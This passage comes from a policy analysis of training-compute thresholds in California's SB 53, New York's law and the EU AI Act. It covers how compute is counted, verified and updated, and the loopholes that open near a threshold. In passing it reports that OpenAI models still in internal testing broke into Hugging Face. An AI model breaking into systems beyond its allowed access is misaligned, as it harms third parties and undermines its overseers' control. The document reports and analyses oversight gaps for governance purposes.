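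The state could still investigate without a reporting duty under SB 53. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can obtain far more detail than an incident report, but officials must first know that something happened, and in July they depended on OpenAI to tell them.

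### What California proposes to cover

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He asked for proposals on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside AI companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California already had two new AI auditing laws, but neither requires developers to be audited.

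The state's Government Operations Agency responded on 18 November with a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services.

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release for the report, lists the main recommendations:

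- The state would set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies", and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and have a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

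These recommendations would address all three possible reasons SB 53 missed the attack. Wider reporting could cover break-ins that injure no one, and checks during training would cover models before release. Standards for all AI companies would apply even to those that had never trained a model above 10^26. None of the listed recommendations includes a compute figure.

It is less clear who would face the heavier duties. The press release promises baseline standards for every developer but also mentions independent oversight of "powerful AI models". *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) says the oversight would apply to "large AI developers", and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions independent monitors for AI labs. These descriptions are consistent if California intends light standards for everyone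 and close supervision for a few companies. The legislature would then have to define "powerful" or "large". If it used 10^26 again, most of Anthropic's 2026 models could fall outside the closer supervision. A test based on company size could cover all of them without requiring anyone to know their training compute.

A wide scope could also cover start-ups that build simple products on someone else's model. These are AI companies in the ordinary sense, but they are the kind of small company that legislators meant SB 53 to spare. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to include as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The report also says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 was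 meant to generate evidence for later laws, and it can't do that well if developers don't have to report the incidents that legislators most need to know about.

By late November, the governor was seeking action on bills within 30 days, according to Saxena. New California laws normally take effect the following January, but Moses notes that a bill with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, can take effect sooner. Until a new law changes the definition, SB 53 does not require incident reporting for a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is among the most capable in the world.

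## Can a developer use secrecy to claim that its model falls below a threshold?

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer can treat its model as below 10^26 operations without telling anyone the total or how it counted. This is harder in the EU, because the European Commission has published counting rules and can demand the figure in confidence. No developer is publicly known to have used secrecy to avoid either threshold, but in the three states one could do so without making any public claim.

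A developer that says its model falls below a threshold might be giving a false total. It might keep accurate records but leave out some of the computation because the law is unclear about what counts. Or the model might really have taken fewer operations than the threshold, as Anthropic reports for most of its 2026 models. If the developer publishes no figures, outsiders can't tell these cases apart. They could use their own estimates to detect a total that was wrong by a factor of ten, but rarely one that was wrong by 20%.

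An official with access to the developer's records could catch a false compute total. The records wouldn't settle a disagreement about what counts toward that total. If a model really is below the threshold, inspecting it won't bring it under an American state law.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

The developer is the first to judge whether its model passes the threshold in every jurisdiction. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should estimate the total training compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its actual and planned compute, and the two weeks start when it learns that the total will pass the threshold. For example, a company that planned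 to stop at 9 × 10^24 operations and then decides to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning has two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission, even if the extra training is not finished by then.

The notice should give the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The Commission receives notices only from developers that estimate their total is above 10^25. If a developer should have sent a notice and didn't, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company. The stricter duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so hiding the total doesn't postpone them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

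California has no notification step. A developer that considers its model to be below 10^26 doesn't publish a transparency report. According to the copy of SB 53 archived by AGORA, only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would break the law by wrongly treating a model as below the threshold, but it wouldn't face this penalty. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also limits these penalties to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

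SB 53 contains no presumption about compute, so in a lawsuit the attorney general would probably have to prove, like any other plaintiff, that training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The law does shift the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to retaliation, such as a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

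In the EU, a developer whose model has crossed 10^25 bears the burden of proof if it argues that the model doesn't belong in the stricter class. The guidelines don't settle who must prove that the model crossed the threshold. If a company claimed a total of 9 × 10^24, the Commission would presumably need evidence against that figure before it could punish a failure to notify. Unlike California's emergency services office, the Commission could start by ordering the company to hand over information.

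### Rebutting the EU's presumption

A developer can send its arguments against the stricter classification with its notice. It has to use actual or forecast test results to show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission strongly advises developers to add the model's design, its number of parameters, the number of training examples, and the techniques used to prepare the data and train the model. Leading developers usually keep these details secret, but refusing to share them with the Commission would weaken the developer's case.

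The Commission also considers how far above the threshold the model is, so a total of 1.2 × 10^25 gives a developer a better case than 1.2 × 10^26. "Most advanced" refers to the best models at the time of the notice, not those of 2023. A developer can't win by pointing to its safety measures because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

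A developer that makes this argument must keep meeting its duties until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the developer's information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

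### What the EU counts

The AI Act's explanatory text counts computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines say more generally that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and they also address less obvious items.

**What counts toward the EU's 10^25 threshold**

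| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
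| Synthetic samples that the developer generates and then throws away while selecting the best | Failed data experiments and research that only taught the staff something |
| | Training helper models, such as a reward model that grades the main model's answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly increase the computation a developer has to count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

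Developers may use any method of estimation, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30%. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 operations, an error of up to 30% means the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model might be above the threshold. The same is true of any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. But the duty to notify depends on the estimate, not on the top of its range.

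A developer may not subtract the 30% margin from its estimate, which must reflect its best judgement. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. But because it can choose its method, it still has some room near the threshold. If counting from the model's design gives 9.5 × 10^24 and counting from chip records gives 1.05 × 10^25, the two figures are within the permitted error of each other, and the developer could choose the lower one.

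A developer could also challenge the counting rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts differently risks a fine and a court case.

### What California counts

Under SB 53's much shorter rule, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York's wording is the same.

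California's SB 53 doesn't list exclusions, permit a margin of error or mention synthetic data. The California Department of Technology repeated the statute's definition when it invited comments on whether to update the definition, but added no rules for counting compute. New York may get clearer rules sooner. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the state's financial regulator has broad authority to write regulations under the RAISE Act, while SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency that administers it.

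A hypothetical model shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. Without the synthetic data, the total is

7 × 10^25 + 2.5 × 10^25 = 9.5 × 10^25

which is 5% below California's threshold. With the synthetic data, it is 1.05 × 10^26, or 5% above.

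A developer that wanted to leave out the computation used to write training data could argue that SB 53 refers to training and modifying a model, and that writing the data is neither. The attorney general could reply that the listed items are only examples of what the total "shall include", and that the developer used this computation to produce the model. Both readings are reasonable, so a company could choose the favourable one in good faith and without falsifying any record.

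The line between synthetic data and reinforcement learning is also blurred. The computation a model uses to write attempts at a task is naturally part of reinforcement learning, which SB 53 names. But a developer could have the model write the attempts beforehand and use the best ones for fine-tuning. The same computation would then look like synthetic data generation, which SB 53 doesn't name, although the model did much the same work.

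Two of the EU's exclusions raise similar questions in California. For example, suppose a Californian developer used 6 × 10^24 of the operations it recorded under reinforcement learning to train a separate reward model. The EU wouldn't count those operations, and the developer could argue that California shouldn't either.

Repeated calculations could matter even more. During training, a computer normally stores intermediate results from the prediction step and reuses them to adjust the parameters. To save memory, developers sometimes discard these results and recalculate them. If they do this for the whole model, they repeat the prediction step, which adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. If the standard formula gives 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the chips would then perform about 9.3 × 10^25. The EU excludes the repeated work from its count, but SB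 53 doesn't address it.

**One hypothetical model under different readings of SB 53**

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus synthetic data, minus the reward model | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, plus repeated calculations in pre-training | 1.18 × 10^26 | Yes |

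The highest total is about 24% above the lowest, and a developer could arrive at any of them without falsifying a record. Differences of this size wouldn't affect whether SB 53 applies to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 operations.

This hypothetical model is far above the EU's threshold under every reading, but a model one tenth the size would be close to it. If the smaller model's developer trained no separate reward model and kept its synthetic data private, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If the synthetic data were public instead, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24. That might tempt a developer to publish the data just to lower its count. The Commission would have grounds to object, because it excludes public data on the reasoning that developers may be unable to tell whether it is synthetic, and a company can tell when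 it generated the data itself.

### Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's compute?

In the EU, a distilled model doesn't inherit the compute used to train its teacher. It does inherit the compute the teacher used to write private training data for it. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and uses a trillion parameters for each token. Its developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The teacher wrote a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token:

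2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. But if the teacher wrote five trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best trillion, writing them took 10^25 operations and the total is 1.6 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold because the discarded text counts too. If the teacher's training also counted, the student's total would be more than 3 × 10^26, which is above the American thresholds as well.

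The EU's answer also depends on how the developer makes the small model. A developer that starts from some of the teacher's weights, instead of training a new model on the teacher's outputs, has to include the compute used to train those weights. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore have compute totals that differ by a factor of 30 or more.

California hasn't settled whether a distilled model's compute includes its teacher's. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities, and keep the smaller model outside SB 53. He suggests that the state may need to count the teacher's compute, though he accepts that it would be hard to trace. The law's present wording gives little support for counting it, because a smaller model trained from scratch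 on a teacher's outputs is not obviously a modification of the teacher and had its own original training run.

If the developer releases both models, the teacher is still a frontier model and needs a transparency report. The gap is wider if the developer keeps the teacher internal and releases only the student. SB 53 would then require a large developer to assess the catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally, but it wouldn't require a transparency report on the model that the public uses.

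The New York State Senate's text of the original bill closed this gap by defining a frontier model to include any model distilled from one above the compute and cost thresholds, however little compute the student took. The definition would have covered tiny students far less capable than their teachers. It would also have missed a student's own student, because the clause applied only to teachers that met the compute and cost thresholds themselves.

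The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, so a developer in New York could now argue that legislators considered covering distilled models and decided against it. The argument isn't conclusive, because the legislators were mostly bringing the law into line with California's, but it makes inheritance harder to defend in New York than in California.

### Building on another company's model

Many companies start from a model that another developer trained and released openly. Curl thinks SB 53 seems to require them to add the original developer's compute to their own, but both the company and the regulator may lack that figure. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. To reach the threshold this way, Airbnb would need a much larger base model than Qwen-2.5 72B, whose training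 took about 8 × 10^24 operations.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer may exclude a company that adds a small amount of training to another developer's model, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. On Curl's reading, a company that adds 10^23 operations to a model that already took 1.2 × 10^26 has produced a frontier model, but the company itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

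The same wording could create a loophole. If one company used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and an unrelated company added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the finished model would be above the threshold, but neither company would have used 10^26 operations. Relatedly, Curl worries that firms such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight by fine-tuning open ones. He proposes counting the cumulative total but limiting the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. He writes that the Department of Technology can update the definition, but under SB 53 it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

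In the EU, a company normally becomes responsible for someone else's model if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the example above, 4 × 10^25 is more than half of 7 × 10^25, so the second company would be responsible. The modified model would also be in the stricter class because the original was. The one-third test doesn't apply to a developer's work on its own model, which the guidelines treat as the same model from the start of pre-training onward.

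Under the guidelines, if the modifying company can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the test changes to a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an original model in the stricter class, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 on its changes before it becomes responsible. A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the total can use only a thirtieth as much. The original developer's secrecy therefore creates extra duties for its customers, not for itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are large enough for this to matter yet.

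### What regulators can demand in confidence

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require safety measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission must protect any trade secrets it receives, so a developer can't refuse to give it a compute figure just because rivals could use it.

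The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, and that the first request focused on systemic risk. It is unclear from this description whether the AI Office asked for total training compute.

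American state officials have fewer routine ways to get the figure. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. Its regulator can require more information in the statement, which could include training totals, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it. But a company that believes it has never trained a model above 10^26 would not file one, so the regulator's request would not reach the companies whose status is most in doubt. California does not require such a statement. Its attorney general can issue subpoenas, but first needs some reason to investigate.

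An employee could provide that reason. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general that a frontier developer has broken the law. It also keeps their reports out of public records. An engineer who keeps records of chip use might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York removed the special protections for employees from its law in March 2026, according to Cooley.

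SB 53 also prohibits some false statements, but the ban doesn't clearly cover a false compute total. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. A false claim that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations would be about compute, not directly about risk. The attorney general would have a simpler case against the company for failing to publish the required report. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would help a developer that followed a plausible reading of the counting rules.

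President Biden's 2023 order gave the federal government a broader right to this information for about 15 months, until President Trump revoked it. Besides reports on large models and computing clusters, the order required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Officials could have used the cluster reports as a rough check. If a company declared a cluster able to reach 10^26 operations in 12 days but no model above that level, they would have had an obvious reason to ask why.

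### Does anyone check the figures?

Ansari finds that the EU, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all rely on compute figures reported by developers. None established an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its relevant training runs. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can ask for the records behind a figure, but those records also come from the developer. Testing a model wouldn't confirm the figure either, because tests measure what the model can do, not how many operations it took to train.

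Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check their claims. But the law relies on developers to determine whether a model is covered at all, and it provides no routine check of that determination. Illinois's audits will leave the same gap because they cover only large frontier developers.

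Cloud providers could do some of the checking now. Their billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these records as ready to use, but they don't cover a company that owns its data centres, and no single provider can see what a customer does elsewhere. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten model designs, though researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

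Electricity use provides a rougher check that also works for private data centres. A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time, but climate simulations and other scientific computing can too. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware could tamper with them. Tamper-resistant meters exist only as proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. For domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters first.

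Even a perfect meter could only detect false totals. In the hypothetical case above, it could confirm that the developer used 1 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data, but the legislature or a court would still have to decide whether those operations count toward the threshold.

### No known dispute over a compute count

No developer is publicly known to have resisted regulation by claiming that its undisclosed compute was below a threshold, and no regulator to have challenged such a claim. The AI Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but there appears to be no published list of the models that developers have notified to the Commission or that the Commission has designated. The Commission may have received notices without publishing them. It did not release the full list of companies that received its August requests, and in September it declined to say which versions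 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The closest American case is the Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI could argue in its defense that Astra is below 10^26, but it isn't known to have done so. Anthropic has twice said publicly that models were below 10^26 without giving totals. It did so in 2025 to correct a writer's mistake and in December 2026 to argue for a lower threshold, not to resist regulation.

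A developer in the EU might have a better defence that doesn't involve compute. 虎嗅网 points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so OpenAI could argue that the duties didn't yet apply to them, however much compute their training used. The guidelines narrow this exception by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others.

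The lack of disputes is weak evidence that developers are counting correctly. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and few models were anywhere near the American threshold at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53, that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. People also can't dispute a count if they don't know it is questionable. A company that privately decides to leave 1 × 10^25 operations out of its total doesn't have to tell California, and the public couldn't distinguish its model from one that was never close to the threshold.

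## How are thresholds updated, and on whose figures?

Lawmakers can change a threshold that misses powerful models or covers too many ordinary ones. The EU gave that power to the European Commission, while California left it with the state Legislature. By December 2026 neither had changed its threshold. France and Germany have pushed for an EU threshold higher than 10^25 operations. Anthropic wants the US Congress to adopt 10^25, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws.

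These demands conflict less than they seem to. The EU has no revenue test, so its compute threshold has to identify dangerous models and exempt small companies. Raising it is the simplest way to exempt more of them. Anthropic would exempt small companies through separate tests of revenue and spending, so it can set the compute threshold low. Both sides still need to know how much compute it takes to train today's models, which most of the people in the debate don't know.

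### How the Commission can change 10^25

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then have three months to object and can extend this by three more. France and Germany can't force a change, and they couldn't block one on their own because the Council can object only by a qualified majority.

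The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. More efficient hardware, however, is a reason to raise it, because it makes compute cheaper, so more companies can cross the threshold with unexceptional models.

The difference is enormous in practice. In 2023, the EU's threshold was a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The same fraction of its estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run, is about 2.4 × 10^26. But suppose the Commission wanted to keep covering the capabilities that 10^25 operations bought in 2023. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, three years of progress would bring the threshold down to

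10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of about 650. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, and this gives some support to the higher threshold. However, developers can match the most advanced models with much less compute than the largest run used, so a threshold tied to that run would miss some models that meet the definition.

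Every input to that calculation is an outside estimate, but the Commission has better evidence. From the notices that developers have had to send it since August 2025, it can estimate how many models a higher threshold would release from the stricter duties. It knows less about how many models a lower threshold would add, although it can request technical documentation for general-purpose models below the current one.

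Raising the threshold would also deprive the Commission of some of that evidence. If the threshold rose to 10^26, developers would no longer have to notify the Commission of models between 10^25 and 10^26. If it later wanted to reverse the change, it would know less about those models than it does today.

### The push to raise the EU's threshold

The Commission planned to use a meeting on 18 September 2025 to brief national governments on updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies.

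Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a model from France's best-known AI developer, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so even a threshold of 2 × 10^25 would probably have exempted it from the EU's presumption. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt much stronger models too. If Anthropic's recent statement is right, these would include most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The Commission could still designate them because of their capabilities, but it would have to start each case itself.

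Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, also supported revising the threshold and adding a new mechanism for rebutting it. Bertuzzi doesn't attribute a particular number to him, and he may not have wanted the threshold raised. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter class, so Bengio presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure. That would make a low threshold more tolerable, because developers of harmless models could leave the stricter class without waiting for the Commission to change the threshold.

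The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six relevant studies in October 2025. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered:

- how to categorise models
- the training-compute thresholds
- the use of safety benchmarks to evaluate systemic risk
- a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk
- how to account for changes in a model's behaviour
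- how to identify high-impact capabilities

The studies on compute and on high-impact capabilities cover the two measurements a revision needs. To set a threshold that fits the Act's definition, the Commission would have to establish which models match the capabilities of the most advanced ones, then look for a compute total that separates them from the rest. No total is likely to separate them cleanly, because an efficient developer such as DeepSeek can come close to the state of the art with far less compute than its rivals.

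Better measurement of capabilities would show how many models each candidate threshold would misclassify. The Commission can demand the compute totals from developers, but outside researchers would still have to use estimates to check its choice of threshold.

Six months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged a change. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and a lower threshold could put a model in the stricter class after its developer had designed the run to avoid it. A higher threshold would exempt companies that had already paid to comply.

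The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave legislators an obvious opportunity to settle the question, but they left the threshold unchanged. That fits the Commission's preference, which Bertuzzi had reported a year earlier, for keeping the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. There is no sign of a delegated act since then, so when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, it had to apply the number negotiators chose in 2023.

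### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the delegated act. The state's Department of Technology must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute, as reproduced by the department, states a purpose for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies working there. If, as Anthropic reports, several models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the present definition of a frontier model doesn't fully achieve its purpose.

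The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will apply
- how complex it is to work out whether the law applies
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

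A compute threshold gives good advance notice, because developers budget for large training runs before they start. It is also fairly simple, although questions about synthetic data and distillation remain unsettled. However, it is hard for outsiders to verify, because they usually have to estimate the total compute.

A lower threshold would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether the leading models are covered. If they estimate that a model used 7 × 10^25 operations, with an error of up to three times either way, the true total could be from about 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. That range includes California's threshold, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model is covered. The whole range is above 10^25, so an outsider could be confident that a threshold of 10^25 would cover the model. The doubtful cases would then be models with estimates near 10^25, which are more numerous but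 less likely to be among the most capable.

The more direct remedy would be to make developers file their compute totals with the state. The statute refers to verification by "parties other than the frontier developer", which could mean an auditor or an official bound to secrecy, so the figure wouldn't have to become public. But the department's review covers three definitions, not filing requirements, so it could suggest one but the law doesn't require it to. Verifiability is also only an aim that the department must weigh with the other criteria, so it could recommend keeping a threshold that outsiders can't check.

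The instruction on federal law could matter most. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. Congress hasn't enacted one. If it adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number. The EU's use of 10^25 is a weaker reason, since the AI Act is foreign law and not obviously an "international standard". New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their own statutes, so a change in California wouldn't automatically change their thresholds.

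The department doesn't appear to have published its first review. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, and the deadline is still a few weeks away. The comments the department collected don't appear to be public either, although its notice allowed it to share every response with the author's name attached. It is therefore unclear which developers commented or what they recommended.

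The comment period closed on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July and six months before Anthropic said that most of its models that year were below 10^26. The department must assess "recent evidence and developments", so it can consider both events, but commenters had no chance to address them.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and listed its 10^26 threshold among the areas where lawmakers should build on the bill. According to Constantin, OpenAI's August 2026 request would not change the definition of a frontier model.

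### Why only the Legislature can change California's number

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations in September 2025, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The committee lists this among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents.

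Two of the other changes also narrowed the law's reach. Legislators raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The second change looks more important now, because with some coverage of models below 10^26, California's law might have applied to the Claude models that its present definition leaves out.

Leaving the decision to the Legislature gives companies more certainty, because the number can't change without a public vote and the governor's signature. It also slows updates. If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of them vote to have it take effect sooner. If efficiency triples each year, which is the usual estimate, developers would by then need only a third of the compute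 they needed in January 2027 to reach the same capability.

**Who can change the compute threshold**

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature | New statute, informed by a yearly report from the Department of Technology |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | Attorney general | Regulation adjusting which developers the law covers |
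| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A state agency | Regulation from 2027 |
| Anthropic's federal framework, June 2026 | Not fully specified | An agency would review the criteria at least yearly |

The committee's analysis, which legislators had before they voted, also lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. At least two of these almost certainly didn't meet the bill's definition. Anthropic had said six months earlier that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the extra training would have had to raise that total more than thirtyfold to reach the threshold. Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for o3 or Gemini 2.0 Pro, so there was little information for checking those examples.

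The analysis explains that frontier models are generally the ones that need the most computation to train, which was the usual view at the time. Its forecast came from the International AI Safety Report, which projected that by 2026 some models would take about 100 times as much computation as in 2023. A hundred times the estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^27 operations, four times the largest total that outsiders have estimated for any model since. That forecast gave legislators good reason to think that leading models would soon be far above 10^26. The analysis also misstates the threshold in SB 1047 as 10^26 operations "per second", as CSIS did.

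California may act before the yearly cycle produces a new definition. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said in November that he would work with legislators starting in January to implement the state's separate report on AI safety, according to Hashim and colleagues. Any bill based on that report would have to define which companies it covers.

### Anthropic's proposal to Congress

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply only to companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

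The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product yet, which falls in the lighter tier under California's revenue test. But a start-up with modest revenue and spending could train a model above 10^25 and have no duties under the framework. Anthropic also accepted that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggested that a capability test might then make sense.

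The money thresholds are no more scientific than the compute threshold. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave $100 million in revenue as an example the company had discussed internally, alongside the same $1 billion in spending. But investors, tax authorities and accountants already examine revenue and spending, so a regulator can check them in more ways than it can check a compute total.

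In October, Politico published a draft bill based on the framework. The document doesn't mention Anthropic, and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated its authorship as unconfirmed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then removed that doubt in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

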